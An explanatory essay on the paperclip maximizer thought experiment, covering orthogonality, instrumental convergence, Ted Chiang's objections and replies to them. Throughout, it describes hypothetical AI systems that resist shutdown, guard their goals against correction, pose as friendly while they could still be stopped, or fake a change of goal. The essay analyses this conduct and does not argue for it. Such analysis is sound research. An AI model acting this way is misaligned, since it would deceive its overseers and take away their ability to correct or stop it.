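# Is the paperclip maximizer a straw man of how intelligent systems behave?

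## What the paperclip story says and what it was meant to show

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined superintelligent AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It is so good at this that it turns the Earth, people included, into paperclips and the machinery for making them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky both used the example in 2003, and it has since become the standard illustration of how a machine could do enormous harm without malice. It has also drawn much ridicule. Some critics find it absurd that anything so clever would care about something so trivial, and others think the story describes companies better than machines. Whether these critics are right depends on what Bostrom and Yudkowsky meant the example to show, which popular retellings have obscured.

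### The scenario in 2003

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) discusses paperclips in two sentences. The paper is about superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, and Bostrom warns at the start that he can offer only a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas about it. One is that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence might be content to serve humanity, with no wish to free itself. Bostrom writes that it also "seems perfectly possible" to have one whose sole goal is something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as it can, and which would fight any attempt to change that goal.

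Bostrom returns to paperclips near the end of the paper, where he considers what could go wrong. The builders might make a machine that serves only themselves. Or a well-meaning team of programmers might make a big mistake in designing the goal system and create a superintelligence whose top goal is making paperclips, and which converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom does not say what the mistake would be, and in his version nobody owns a paperclip business or orders paperclips. He then describes a subtler failure, in which a future that seems desirable at first turns out to have lost things essential to human flourishing. The paper still concludes that the safest course is probably to build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care.

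Yudkowsky had already mentioned paperclips in public on 11 March 2003, on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical future technology. He described a class of hostile AIs as "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips", and added that this seems stupid to us only because we judge it with the whole of our moral outlook. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden more than four months later, but he must have written it some time before that, and Yudkowsky mentioned paperclips without explanation, as one might with an example already in circulation.

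It is unclear who thought of the paperclip maximizer first. In *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), a podcast conversation published by his research institute, MIRI, Yudkowsky said "As far as I know, it's me", but admitted that it could still be Bostrom. The LessWrong wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* entry at one point credited conversations between the two men, and later credited Yudkowsky alone. Who came first matters little, except that the two have given different accounts of how the machine gets its goal.

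### Goals, means and the two theses

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps achieve a final goal. Suppose someone loves playing the piano and takes a dull job to pay for lessons. Playing is a final goal, and the job is an instrumental one.

The paperclip maximizer has exactly one final goal, which makes it easy to write down. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, scores a future by the number of paperclips in it multiplied by the seconds that each one lasts. If the first paperclip lasts t₁ seconds, the second t₂ and so on, the score is

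U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

and the agent always takes the action that it expects to yield the highest U. It need not be a perfect calculator. It only has to prefer, of the actions it has managed to evaluate, the one that it expects to lead to more paperclips. Steel, electricity and human cooperation matter to it just so far as they raise the sum. Human life has no term of its own in the formula, positive or negative.

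A paperclip maximizer could be brilliant, according to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a mind of almost any ability could have almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, as if intelligence and final goals were the two axes of a graph, with possible minds at nearly every point. For example, a machine that outthinks every living physicist could want nothing for its own sake except to play chess.

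In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky argues for the thesis by supposing that a visitor from another dimension offered our civilization a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip we made. We would find very good ways of making paperclips. We would keep growing food, because starving people make none, and we would research better methods. If aliens attacked, we would defend ourselves. We could plan all of this without caring about paperclips for their own sake. Yudkowsky claims that an agent that did want paperclips for their own sake could plan just as well, with no flaw in its reasoning and no strange patch in its code to keep it on task. It would need to answer two factual questions, how many paperclips a given policy would produce and which policy would produce the most, and then act on the answers.

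The bribe shows that the plans exist and that intelligence can find them. Neither the bribe nor the thesis explains how anyone would come to build an agent that follows them without being bribed. The thesis also does not depend on the machine being ignorant of ethics. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans at ethics, so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning. He thought that what it did with its conclusions would depend on the motives its designers had given it.

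There is a real philosophical disagreement here over "moral internalism," the view that sincerely judging an act to be right already gives one some motive to do it. If that held for every possible mind, a paperclip maximizer that understood ethics would have at least some motive not to make paperclips. Yudkowsky put the denial of moral internalism under the heading of orthogonality in a list of propositions that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) answered one by one. Caplan agreed that AIs are "not automatically nice" but found the rest of the wording too full of jargon to say whether he agreed. Yudkowsky told Harris that human values might well shift as people got smarter, and that he had some reservations about Bostrom's word "orthogonal" for that reason. His point was that a mind need not be like ours in this respect.

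Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) gave an early version of it, arguing that without special precautions even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) summarizes the reasoning: a machine with the goal of playing good chess has a reason to stay on, because it can't play while it is off.

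The argument doesn't require anyone to build in a survival instinct or a taste for lying. Yudkowsky compares the machine to a conman who takes no pleasure in deceiving people but does it because he wants their money. A paperclip maximizer would likewise have a reason to pass as friendly while humans could still stop it, and so would a machine whose goal was to make giant diamonds or put out every star. Nor would such a machine need to hate people to harm them, since their bodies contain atoms it could use for something else.

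The machine's refusal to change its goal comes from the same reasoning about means. An agent judges every option by the goals it has when it chooses. If it now wants paperclips, turning itself into an agent that wants poetry would lead to fewer paperclips, so it will decline. Bostrom argued similarly that someone who really cares about you also wants to go on caring, and would not try to become a person who wished you harm. He limited the argument to minds with a definite, clearly identified top goal, a condition that later retellings tend to omit. Humans, with their shifting and competing drives, may have no such goal, and Bostrom said that the reasoning need not apply to us.

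With both theses in hand, one can go through the story and see what holds up each part of it.

| Step in the story | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Someone builds a superintelligence | An assumption about technology, which neither thesis supports |
| Its only final goal is paperclips | The orthogonality thesis, which allows the combination, plus some account of how the goal got there |
| It understands human ethics and carries on | The orthogonality thesis |
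| It resists shutdown and any change to its goal | Instrumental convergence |
| It takes all the matter and energy within reach | Instrumental convergence |
| Nobody manages to stop it | An assumption about power: Bostrom thought the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rival |

### Possible, likely, literal

People who argue about the story often argue about different claims. One is that such a mind is possible. Another is that such a mind is likely if we keep building AI as we do now. A third is that a real AI would want actual paperclips.

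Bostrom and Yudkowsky both asserted that such a mind is possible. Bostrom used the example in 2003 only to make that point, in a list of ways artificial minds might differ from ours. Yudkowsky put it more strongly, calling it true "as a matter of computer science".

Bostrom and Yudkowsky differ on how likely a paperclip maximizer is. Bostrom writes in his paper that a mistake in the goal system "could result" in one, but he gives no odds. He argues for care because the choice of a superintelligence's top goal might determine the whole future. Yudkowsky told Harris that it is technically difficult to get an AI to adopt a particular set of goals and keep them, and predicted that it will instead do "something random". He did not think the problem was unsolvable, but he feared that a careless version could be finished two years before a safe one. He was therefore claiming that a powerful AI with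 a worthless goal is a likely result of careless work. Some critics reject this forecast because they think paperclip-like goals are too dull or too unnatural to arise.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom predicted literal paperclips. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky explains that the word stands for anything worthless "even from a very cosmopolitan perspective", meaning that we would find no value in it however generously we tried to appreciate alien values. Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), based on an interview with Bostrom, also says that the paperclips could be anything. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, by Multicore, Dixon-Luinenburg and Raemon, says that paperclips worked as an example because nobody was at all likely to build a machine to maximize them and because, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, they carry no emotional charge. But an example chosen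 for being unlikely is easy to mistake for a silly forecast, and showing that no AI will ever pursue paperclips refutes a claim that neither man made.

### A goal that nobody chose

The version most people know is about a careless order. In O'Reilly's *Maximizing paper clips*, someone tells the AI to make lots of paperclips, and then nothing can stop it. The moral, as in stories about genies and wishes, is to be careful what you ask for.

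Yudkowsky has said repeatedly that this was not the lesson he intended. As he recalled it to Harris, the example began as a reply to someone who felt that we shouldn't constrain minds smarter than ours because whatever they create will surely be worthwhile. Yudkowsky answered that a powerful AI might end up with a "randomly rolled utility function", a set of preferences nobody picked, under which the best possible outcome happened to be a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip. People retelling the example turned it into a story about a paperclip factory whose AI takes over the universe. He objects that the first general AI will come from a research lab trying to build one, and that the people in such labs are "not dumb enough" to tell it to make paperclips.

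Yudkowsky fears a failure in training. Developers today make an AI largely by gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a network a little at a time so that its outputs score better on some measure. He compares this with natural selection, which "scored" our ancestors on how many copies of their genes they left. It produced creatures who want hundreds of other things, such as food, company and music, and hardly anyone explicitly aims to spread their genes. Training could likewise produce a machine that scores well on what its developers measure but wants something else. Multicore and colleagues use the field's terms to distinguish two kinds of failure. In an outer alignment failure, humans give the AI the wrong goal. In an inner alignment failure, they try to give it one goal, but its internal processes settle on another, which may look completely arbitrary from outside.

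This distinction matters for the charge that the story is silly. A machine clever enough to grasp what we meant might solve the problem of a badly worded order. But a machine with a goal that nobody chose can understand our wishes perfectly and still pursue that goal instead.

It is harder to say how far the restatement describes what Yudkowsky had in mind in 2003. The March message does not mention where the machine's goal came from, so it neither confirms nor contradicts his later account. The careless order is not purely a journalists' distortion. Bostrom had already warned in his 2003 paper that we need to be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, because we might get it, and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he put the paperclip AI in charge of a factory. Both lessons drawn from the paperclip example therefore have reputable sources.

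### Two objections

According to the insight objection, a superintelligence would reflect on its goal and see that it is not worth pursuing. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has argued this way, and those who agree with him think a machine that could rebuild the planet without asking why would lack part of what we mean by intelligence.

Chiang also makes the projection objection, which holds that the scenario describes the economic culture of the people who wrote it rather than a likely machine. On this reading, people who work close to technology companies imagined a machine that behaves like one, growing without limit and ignoring what it destroys.

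## Ted Chiang's argument that a superintelligence would question its own goal

Ted Chiang's essay on Silicon Valley's fear of AI, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, appeared in BuzzFeed News in December 2017. Chiang (2017) begins with a version of the paperclip story that Elon Musk had told Vanity Fair earlier that year. An AI given the job of picking strawberries keeps redesigning itself to do the job better. It decides that it would pick the most by destroying civilization and turning the whole surface of the Earth into strawberry fields, and people die as a side effect.

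Chiang thinks this machine lacks insight. In psychology, insight means recognizing one's own condition, as when someone with a mental illness knows that they are ill. Chiang also uses the word more broadly, for the ability to notice patterns in one's own behavior. He considers this a kind of thinking about one's own thinking, which most humans can do and animals can't, and he believes it would be the best test of whether an AI had reached human-level cognition. The machines in doomsday stories fail this test because, although they solve problems that no human could, they never step back, as almost every adult has, and ask whether their "current course of action is really a good idea."

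Much of the essay is about corporations, which Chiang thinks lack insight in the same way, and he doesn't set out his argument about machines in steps. It can be put like this:

1. A superintelligence can do any kind of thinking that an ordinary adult can do.
2. Ordinary adults can step back from what they are doing and ask whether it is a good idea.
3. So a superintelligence could ask whether it is a good idea to cover the planet with strawberry fields.
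4. Sooner or later, it would ask.
5. Having asked, it would realize that the fields are a bad idea.
6. Having realized that, it would stop.
7. So a superintelligence would not cover the planet with strawberry fields.

Hardly anyone disputes that a superintelligence could question its goal. If it exceeds us in virtually all domains, it exceeds us at self-examination too. The disagreement is about what it would conclude. Chiang writes that the machine "ought to realize" that the strawberry fields aren't in its own or anyone else's best interests. They are plainly not in ours, but whether they are in the machine's depends on what it wants. If it wants only strawberries, the fields serve its interests very well. For this reason, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, deny that a highly intelligent machine would have to find a goal like computing the decimals of π dumb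 and pursue art or human happiness instead. They cite the philosopher David Hume, who held that reason is the slave of the passions and that no amount of reasoning can produce a passion.

An AI could have insight in the psychological sense and still keep its goal. A strawberry-picking AI could know that it thinks about strawberries all day, that it does so because its programmers made a mistake, and that every human finds this pathetic. It would then pass Chiang's test, but it could go on planting strawberries. For it to stop, Chiang needs it to also disapprove of what it has learned about itself.

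Early replies to Chiang mostly ignored this point. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander was more interested in what Chiang had said about capitalism. His *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) does say that a future AI may know what humans value without caring, much as Facebook "knows" that people enjoy seeing their friends offline but has no incentive to act on it. When a reader complained that he had left Chiang's actual argument unanswered, Alexander said he would answer an argument if Chiang got around to making one, and linked to his own *Superintelligence FAQ*. That was unfair, since Chiang had made a definite claim about what intelligent minds do. Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, praised Alexander's reply in a 2018 blog post, *Two excellent contemporary writers*, and said he had nothing to add, though he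 added a good deal three years later.

### How an agent scores a change of goal

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, asks the reader to imagine being a superintelligent paperclip maximizer that has been prompted to wonder whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal than making paperclips. An agent judges every option by the goal it already has, so the maximizer would ask whether keeping its goal or switching would lead to more paperclips.

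Some invented numbers show how lopsided the comparison usually is. Suppose that the machine has already made 1 billion paperclips. If it keeps its goal, it expects an 80% chance of building all the factories it wants and ending up with 1,000 billion, at the cost of every forest on Earth. There is a 20% chance that people stop it first, in which case the forests survive and the paperclips stay at 1 billion. If it switches to preserving ecosystems, it will close its factories at once. The expected number of paperclips, in billions, is

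keep: 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 1 = 800.2

switch: 1

| | Keep the paperclip goal | Switch to preserving ecosystems |
|---|---|---|
| Expected paperclips | 800.2 billion | 1 billion |
| Expected share of forests that survive | 20% | 100% |

The machine can calculate the forest figures as well as any ecologist, and it can predict that most humans would base their choice on them. But it uses the paperclip figures, because its goal is to make paperclips, and so it keeps that goal. It would do so even if its chance of building the factories were only 1%, since keeping the goal would still be worth about 11 billion paperclips, compared with 1 billion if it changed its goal.

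Häggström was replying to the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who argue that the paperclip story uses two meanings of "intelligence". They had asked what its defenders suppose goes on in such a machine: is it unable to reflect on its goals, or does it not bother, or does it reflect and never revise them, or does it revise them and then not act? Häggström's answers amount to four statements about a superintelligence:

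1. It would be able to reflect on its final goals.
2. It would sometimes do so, though it is unclear how often.
3. It would rarely or never change them as a result, except in special situations involving other agents.
4. It would act on whatever goals it then had, whether old or new.

Häggström agrees with Chiang that a superintelligence could reflect and, with some hesitation, that it would. Humans seem to take stock of their lives more than less intelligent animals do, and "extrapolating wildly" one might expect a superintelligence to do so even more, but he thinks this could depend on how its designers build it. He also points out that a superintelligence would have to reflect a great deal on its instrumental goals. Contrary to Chiang's picture, then, a paperclip maximizer would ask whether each mine and factory it planned was a good idea, but it would judge each one by how many paperclips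 would result.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström a question close to Chiang's. Why can't such a brilliant machine look beyond paperclips, see that ecosystems are worth more by some deeper measure, and change its goal? Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximizer. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal, by some standard of worth it already held. This follows from what "final goal" means in the story. But the story also makes the strong assumption that a mind can be superintelligent and have a fixed final goal with no such condition attached, and the definition won't persuade anyone who doubts this.

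### Agents that do rewrite their goals

An agent has to make the comparison in a particular way for it to protect its goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out mathematically when an agent that is able to rewrite itself will leave its goal alone. Their agents have a utility function, a rule that gives each moment a score between 0 and 1. An agent adds up the scores it expects, counting each step into the future for a bit less than the one before:

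total = u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + …

Here u₀ is the score now, u₁ is the score one step later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weight given to later scores shrinks.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing machine that gets its score from winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that the discount factor γ is 0.9 and that honest play would earn an average of 0.6 per step. Honest play is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 in total, since the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10. A "hedonistic" agent rates each future moment by the utility function it will have by then, so it expects 1 × 10 = 10 from the bug and exploits it. A "realistic" agent rates the whole future by its current utility function. It predicts that its altered self would have no reason to win at chess, so exploiting the bug would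 lead to fewer wins and a total below 6. It therefore leaves the bug alone.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent will only change itself in ways that are harmless when judged by its original goal. They also describe an "ignorant" agent, which doesn't realize that changing itself will change what it does later. It is indifferent to such changes and may make a damaging one by accident.

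So high intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that a machine will keep its goal. The machine must also judge the future by what it wants now. This supports Chiang's argument only a little, because neither of the agents that lose their goals does so by seeing that something else is more worthwhile. The hedonistic chess player has given itself a permanent perfect score, and in the worst case it will care only about surviving to enjoy it. The ignorant agent could end up with any goal.

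A more recent philosophical challenge, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025), argues that an agent can abandon its goal without making a mistake about means and ends. The agent hasn't yet failed at the goal while it still has it, and failing no longer counts against the agent once it has dropped the goal. A critic in a LessWrong discussion tested this argument on a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she knows that she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. According to the paper, she can leave the button alone without being irrational at any point. The critic objected that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and knows that she won't get one.

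The critic seems to be right about any agent that judges whole futures by what it wants now. Southan, Ward and Semler hold that nothing forbids a rational agent from dropping its goal, but one of them stressed in the discussion that this doesn't predict what an agent will do. Even if they are right, Chiang's argument also requires the machine to find a reason to drop its goal. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow takes a position between theirs and Häggström's. Gallow used decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires and found that rationality biases them toward keeping those desires but doesn't guarantee that they will.

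### Threats and bargains

Sometimes an agent can serve its old goal best by giving it up. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI, which wants to preserve ecosystems, has captured the paperclip maximizer and can read its source code. The captor threatens to smash the maximizer and then destroy every paperclip it comes across unless the maximizer adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximizer does so, the captor promises to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips.

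The maximizer compares roughly no paperclips with 10¹⁷ and rewrites its goal. It would do so even if it thought there was only a one in a thousand chance that its captor was honest, because the expected number of paperclips would still be 10¹⁴. Häggström adds that the result depends on the machine's theory of rational choice. It obeys under the two classical theories, causal and evidential decision theory. It seemingly would not obey under functional decision theory, which is newer and more controversial, and which appeals to some people partly because an agent following it could make itself immune to this kind of blackmail.

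Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that less exotic bargains could have the same effect. In their example, a paperclip maximizer reaches human-level intelligence and realizes that its programmers will probably turn it off. It considers promising to look after their welfare, but they would know it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. It instead changes its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, because it expects to make more paperclips that way than if they switched it off. Later it adds the flourishing of humanity as a third goal and weights all three equally. As a result, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it becomes powerful enough to do so.

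That ending is happier than in most versions of the story, but the machine reaches it without the kind of insight Chiang describes, because it never decides that paperclips are a silly thing to want. Miller and colleagues give three conditions that would account for most such changes. The machine must expect the change to serve its old goal, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to see its goal at least in part. A machine that quickly became the most powerful agent around would not meet these conditions and would probably keep its goal. Even a weaker machine would rather pretend to have changed, if it could get away with it.

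The same pressures can make a machine harder for others to deal with. Suppose that two agents must split $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that visibly makes itself strongly averse to receiving less than $80 will probably get $80. If both agents do this, both get nothing. A machine may also change its goal to become better at blackmail.

A series of sensible bargains can even turn a goal upside down. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance and seal it by both adopting the same mixed goal, half paperclips and half thumbtacks. They then meet a third machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they come to share its tastes. Suppose that fighting would leave the allies with 100 trillion of each item, and that giving in would leave them with 300 trillion thumbtacks and no paperclips. By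 their mixed goal, fighting scores

½ × 100 + ½ × 100 = 100

and giving in scores

½ × 0 + ½ × 300 = 150

so they give in. The machine that began by wanting nothing but paperclips now wants to get rid of them. It could have protected itself by refusing in advance any later change that its original goal would not also favor, though its allies might then have trusted it less.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the orthogonality thesis needs qualifying. They distinguish a strong version, in which nearly any goal can be combined with nearly any level of intelligence in any environment, from a weak version, in which each such combination is possible in at least one environment. Their examples count only against the strong version. In a crowded world of equally matched machines, fierce competition might push them all toward similar goals, but these would be goals that help them survive among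 rivals and need not include kindness to humans.

### Why wake-up calls work on people

Chiang observes that people often get carried away pursuing a goal and don't notice until a friend, a relative or a therapist points it out. He is right that this happens, and that we think better of people who listen. Suppose a lawyer is working eighty hours a week to become a partner when an old friend remarks that her son has started calling the babysitter "Mom". The lawyer is horrified and cuts her hours. She already cared more about her son than about becoming a partner, so the friend made her notice she was neglecting him but didn't give her a new value.

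Suppose she gives equal weight to her career, her family and her health, and would rate her present life 9, 2 and 3 on them, for a total of 14. With shorter hours she would rate it 6, 8 and 7, for a total of 21. She judges her career by its effect on the other things she values, and finds that it harms them too much. If she valued only her career, the same change would lower her score from 9 to 6, and the friend's remark would only distract her from work.

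A paperclip maximizer values only paperclips. Miller and colleagues ask what you could say to one that was about to turn your body into paperclips but had agreed to hear you out. If it had made an arithmetic error, pointing it out might save your life. Otherwise, it is hard to think of anything that would matter to it except a reason why sparing you would eventually lead to more paperclips.

One might object that people sometimes change more deeply than the lawyer did. They convert to a religion, or come to care about strangers they used to despise, and it isn't obvious that they were always serving some older value. Häggström explains such changes by saying that we don't know our own final goals very well, if we have any. We try out different lives until one suits us, and other people can influence what we end up wanting. He sees this flexibility as a symptom of confusion more than of intelligence,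 and says that the nearest human equivalent of a paperclip maximizer's dedication is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. The comparison helps Chiang more than Häggström may have intended. Many addicts desperately want to quit, and they can want this because they still care about things other than heroin.

The best evidence for Chiang's side comes from the physicist Max Tegmark. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he notes that people often change their goals dramatically as they learn and become more intelligent. He knows of no evidence that this stops above some level of intelligence, and sees hints that more intelligent people may change their goals more. His main example is contraception. He argues that we understand evolution selected us to reproduce, find that goal rather banal, and routinely thwart it because we are loyal only to our own jumble of emotional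 preferences.

Tegmark's concern was that a friendly AI might outgrow the goal of protecting human values, just as we outgrew the "goal" of our genes. This should worry anyone who expects a machine to keep whatever goals its designers gave it, but it doesn't suggest that the machine would become wise. People who use contraceptives are following desires that evolution happened to leave them with, such as the desire for sex and for a manageable family, rather than a higher purpose they discovered by pure reason. A machine could likewise find its designers' intentions banal and pursue some odd preference of its own.

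A mind with a single goal might still come to reject it if three disputed claims were all true, a condition Häggström calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The claims are that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that moral internalism holds in a form strong enough to make the agent act on them. Häggström is skeptical, but he accepts that if all three were true, most of his argument would fail and one could expect the paperclip maximizer to give up paperclips. He also admits that his reply to Lindenfors was a bit circular, since it assumed that a stable goal of that kind is possible. Chiang's argument doesn't need these claims, because he appeals to ordinary adults having second thoughts, which they can do whether or not there are objective moral truths.

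More recently, in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, an interview with Crockett (2025), Chiang said that AI systems have no preferences and that this will be true of any system we build in the foreseeable future. If so, they can't want to pick strawberries or question that goal. His 2017 essay, by contrast, was about a machine that does pursue a goal and should be intelligent enough to question it.

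Chiang's objection that a superintelligence would have the insight to question its goal is strong against a strawberry-growing machine with many values, but weak if the machine has only one. Chiang could fairly say that every intelligent mind we know well has many values, and that the single-minded genius is an invention of the people who tell the story. Researchers can test how far real AI models have mixed motives. But having several values would not be enough, because some of them must also weigh against what the machine is doing. If it cared about people and forests as well as strawberries, it would have good reasons to stop long before it had covered the planet. A machine that cared about only strawberries and raspberries might well reconsider its plan and change it only by planting some raspberries too.

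## Ted Chiang's reading of the scenario as a portrait of capitalism

Chiang's 2017 essay is mostly about companies. The strawberry story sounds absurd to most people, and Chiang asks why so many technologists take it seriously. He suspects this is because they are used to startups, which behave much like the strawberry-picking AI. He says every startup would like to grow exponentially, destroy its competitors and end up with a monopoly. When Uber needed more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. Chiang considers this predatory lending, although Uber presented it as disrupting the auto loan industry.

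Chiang thinks companies also lack insight. The people who run them can presumably ask whether they are doing any good, but capitalism doesn't reward them for asking, and it pushes them to accept whatever the market decides as their definition of "good". We therefore expect governments to restrain companies. Chiang thinks governments have left the internet almost entirely unregulated, and he sees the same lack of control in the doomsday stories, whose tellers insist that an off switch would be useless.

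Chiang concludes that Silicon Valley's capitalists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He argues that Bill Gates and Elon Musk expect a superintelligence to stop at nothing because that was their own attitude in business, and that technologists can't conceive of moderation as a virtue. He thinks their fears are probably genuine. If the warnings were a trick to distract the public from what technology companies do, he reasons, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook should have been issuing the loudest ones, but Zuckerberg was fairly relaxed about AI.

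Chiang made a broader claim in 2021 on the journalist Ezra Klein's podcast. According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he was asked whether we should fear superintelligent machines that replicate themselves. He answered that most fears about AI "are best understood as fears about capitalism". In an extract in kottke.org's *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*, he asks listeners to imagine that the whole world is run like Denmark, with universal health care, child care for everyone and perhaps a basic income. He thinks we would then worry much less about new technology, because we mostly worry about companies using it to lay people off.

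In a 2023 New Yorker essay, Chiang offered his own doomsday scenario, in which companies with powerful AI destroy the environment and the working class for the sake of shareholder value. He describes capitalism as the machine that will do anything to stop us from turning it off. idiolect's *Capitalism is the machine* (2024) reproduces the passage. *Imagining an Alternative to AI-Supercharged Capitalism* quotes another part of the essay, where Chiang compares AI to the consulting firm McKinsey, which managers hire so they can blame someone else for what they wanted to do anyway.

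More recently, Chiang called companies' talk of thinking machines a "smokescreen" for increasing their power over people (Gamereactor, *Science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has already dismissed the romanticised idea of AI*). That is harsher than what he said in 2017. But here he was discussing the suggestion that machines might make better decisions than we do, not fears of extinction, so he may still think those fears are sincere.

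Chiang argues that companies behave like the imagined AI, that technologists find the story convincing for this reason, and that the danger is therefore imaginary. The first claim is much better supported than the other two.

### How far companies resemble the machine

Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* had compared the two some years before Chiang did. The novelist Charles Stross developed the comparison in more detail in a speech to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, also in December 2017. In *Dude, you broke the future!*, Stross (2018) calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". The law lets a company own property, sign contracts and go to court as if it were a person, and the company can outlive everyone in it. It replaces its employees much as a body replaces its cells, and it may remove even a chief executive who damages the business.

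Companies have different stated goals, such as making electric cars, brewing beer or selling life insurance, but they all need revenue, because a company without it goes bankrupt or gets bought by a bigger one. Stross recognizes this as instrumental convergence. A brewer and an insurer, for example, will both look for new markets and lobby for laws that suit them.

It is less obvious why a company that already makes plenty of money should have to keep growing. The writer and technology activist Cory Doctorow gives a reason in Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced*. A share is a claim on a company's future earnings, so investors pay far more for a company that they expect to grow. Suppose that a company will pay its owners $1 billion next year, and that investors want a return of 10% a year. By the standard formula, the company is worth, in billions of dollars,

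if payments stay flat: 1 / 0.10 = 10

if payments grow by 8% a year: 1 / (0.10 − 0.08) = 50

If investors learned that the company's growth was over, it would lose 80% of its value, even though it was still paying out just as much money. Executives paid in shares would lose money too. Even an executive who greatly valued moderation would be under the same pressure to keep the company growing, so the personal attitudes of founders, which Chiang emphasizes, may matter less than he thinks.

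Stross points out an important limit to the likeness. A paperclip maximizer has a single goal, whereas a company has several: its stated purpose, profit, expansion, and the wishes of whoever is in charge. Companies also face restraints that the story leaves out. One is regulation, which Stross credits for making cars much safer than they were in the 1930s, when turn signals were optional, or the 1950s, when seat belts were not standard. He adds that road accidents still kill about one and a quarter million people a year. Competition is another restraint. According to Stross, the typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, once lasted 60 years and now lasts less than 20.

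A company's employees can also act on conscience by quitting, leaking documents or refusing an order. The journalist Mark O'Connell recounts in The Irish Times that a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 in protest at what he saw as its irresponsible approach to building superintelligence. A paperclip maximizer has no employees who could object in these ways, unless it needs human help.

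But conscience often fails to change what a company does. In his 2025 interview with Crockett, Chiang asked why large corporations behave so much worse than most of the people who work for them. Suppose an engineer finds that a product makes its users miserable and tells her manager. The manager agrees with her, but his bonus depends on how many hours people spend using the product. His boss agrees too, but she has promised investors 8% growth. The product might then stay as it is, even though all three know what would be good for its users.

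Companies therefore show that an organization can be full of people who understand human values and still act against those values. This is evidence against the idea that anything clever enough to know what we care about would necessarily respect it. It is weaker evidence that a paperclip maximizer is possible, because the engineer's company goes wrong when responsibility is divided among people who each want several things, while the maximizer is supposed to be a single agent that wants one thing.

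The comparison also creates a problem for Chiang's own insight objection. The objection relies on ordinary adults being capable of insight, but he says that companies, which consist of ordinary adults, lack it. He could answer that a superintelligence would have a mind of its own, whereas a company has none. That saves the objection, but it makes companies a worse guide to how a superintelligence would behave.

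### Why technologists might believe the story

Scott Alexander replied to Chiang's essay in January 2018. He reads Chiang as accusing a whole region of California of projection, the psychological term for seeing one's own faults in others. As a psychiatrist, Alexander distrusts this kind of diagnosis. In his example, a patient says she thinks her husband hates their children, and an amateur therapist decides that she is the one who hates them, but the husband turns out to be abusing them.

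Alexander also complains that anyone can find resemblances anywhere. He gives the example that Einstein was a superstar who helped physics departments suck up money from the humanities, so he imagined black holes, stars that suck up everything around them. Similarly, Watson and Crick worked closely together, so they imagined DNA as two intertwined strands. These explanations are silly, but they fit about as neatly as Chiang's does, even though black holes and DNA are real.

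Critics who attribute the fear of AI to projection disagree about what technologists are projecting. Chiang thinks technologists saw nothing wrong with ruthlessness while they were the ones practicing it, and worry only that something else might be better at it. Doctorow, by contrast, wrote in a 2017 Boing Boing post about Stross's speech that captains of industry are projecting their fear of the businesses they nominally command. If approving of their companies and fearing them would both lead technologists to the same belief about AI, we can learn little about either attitude from that belief.

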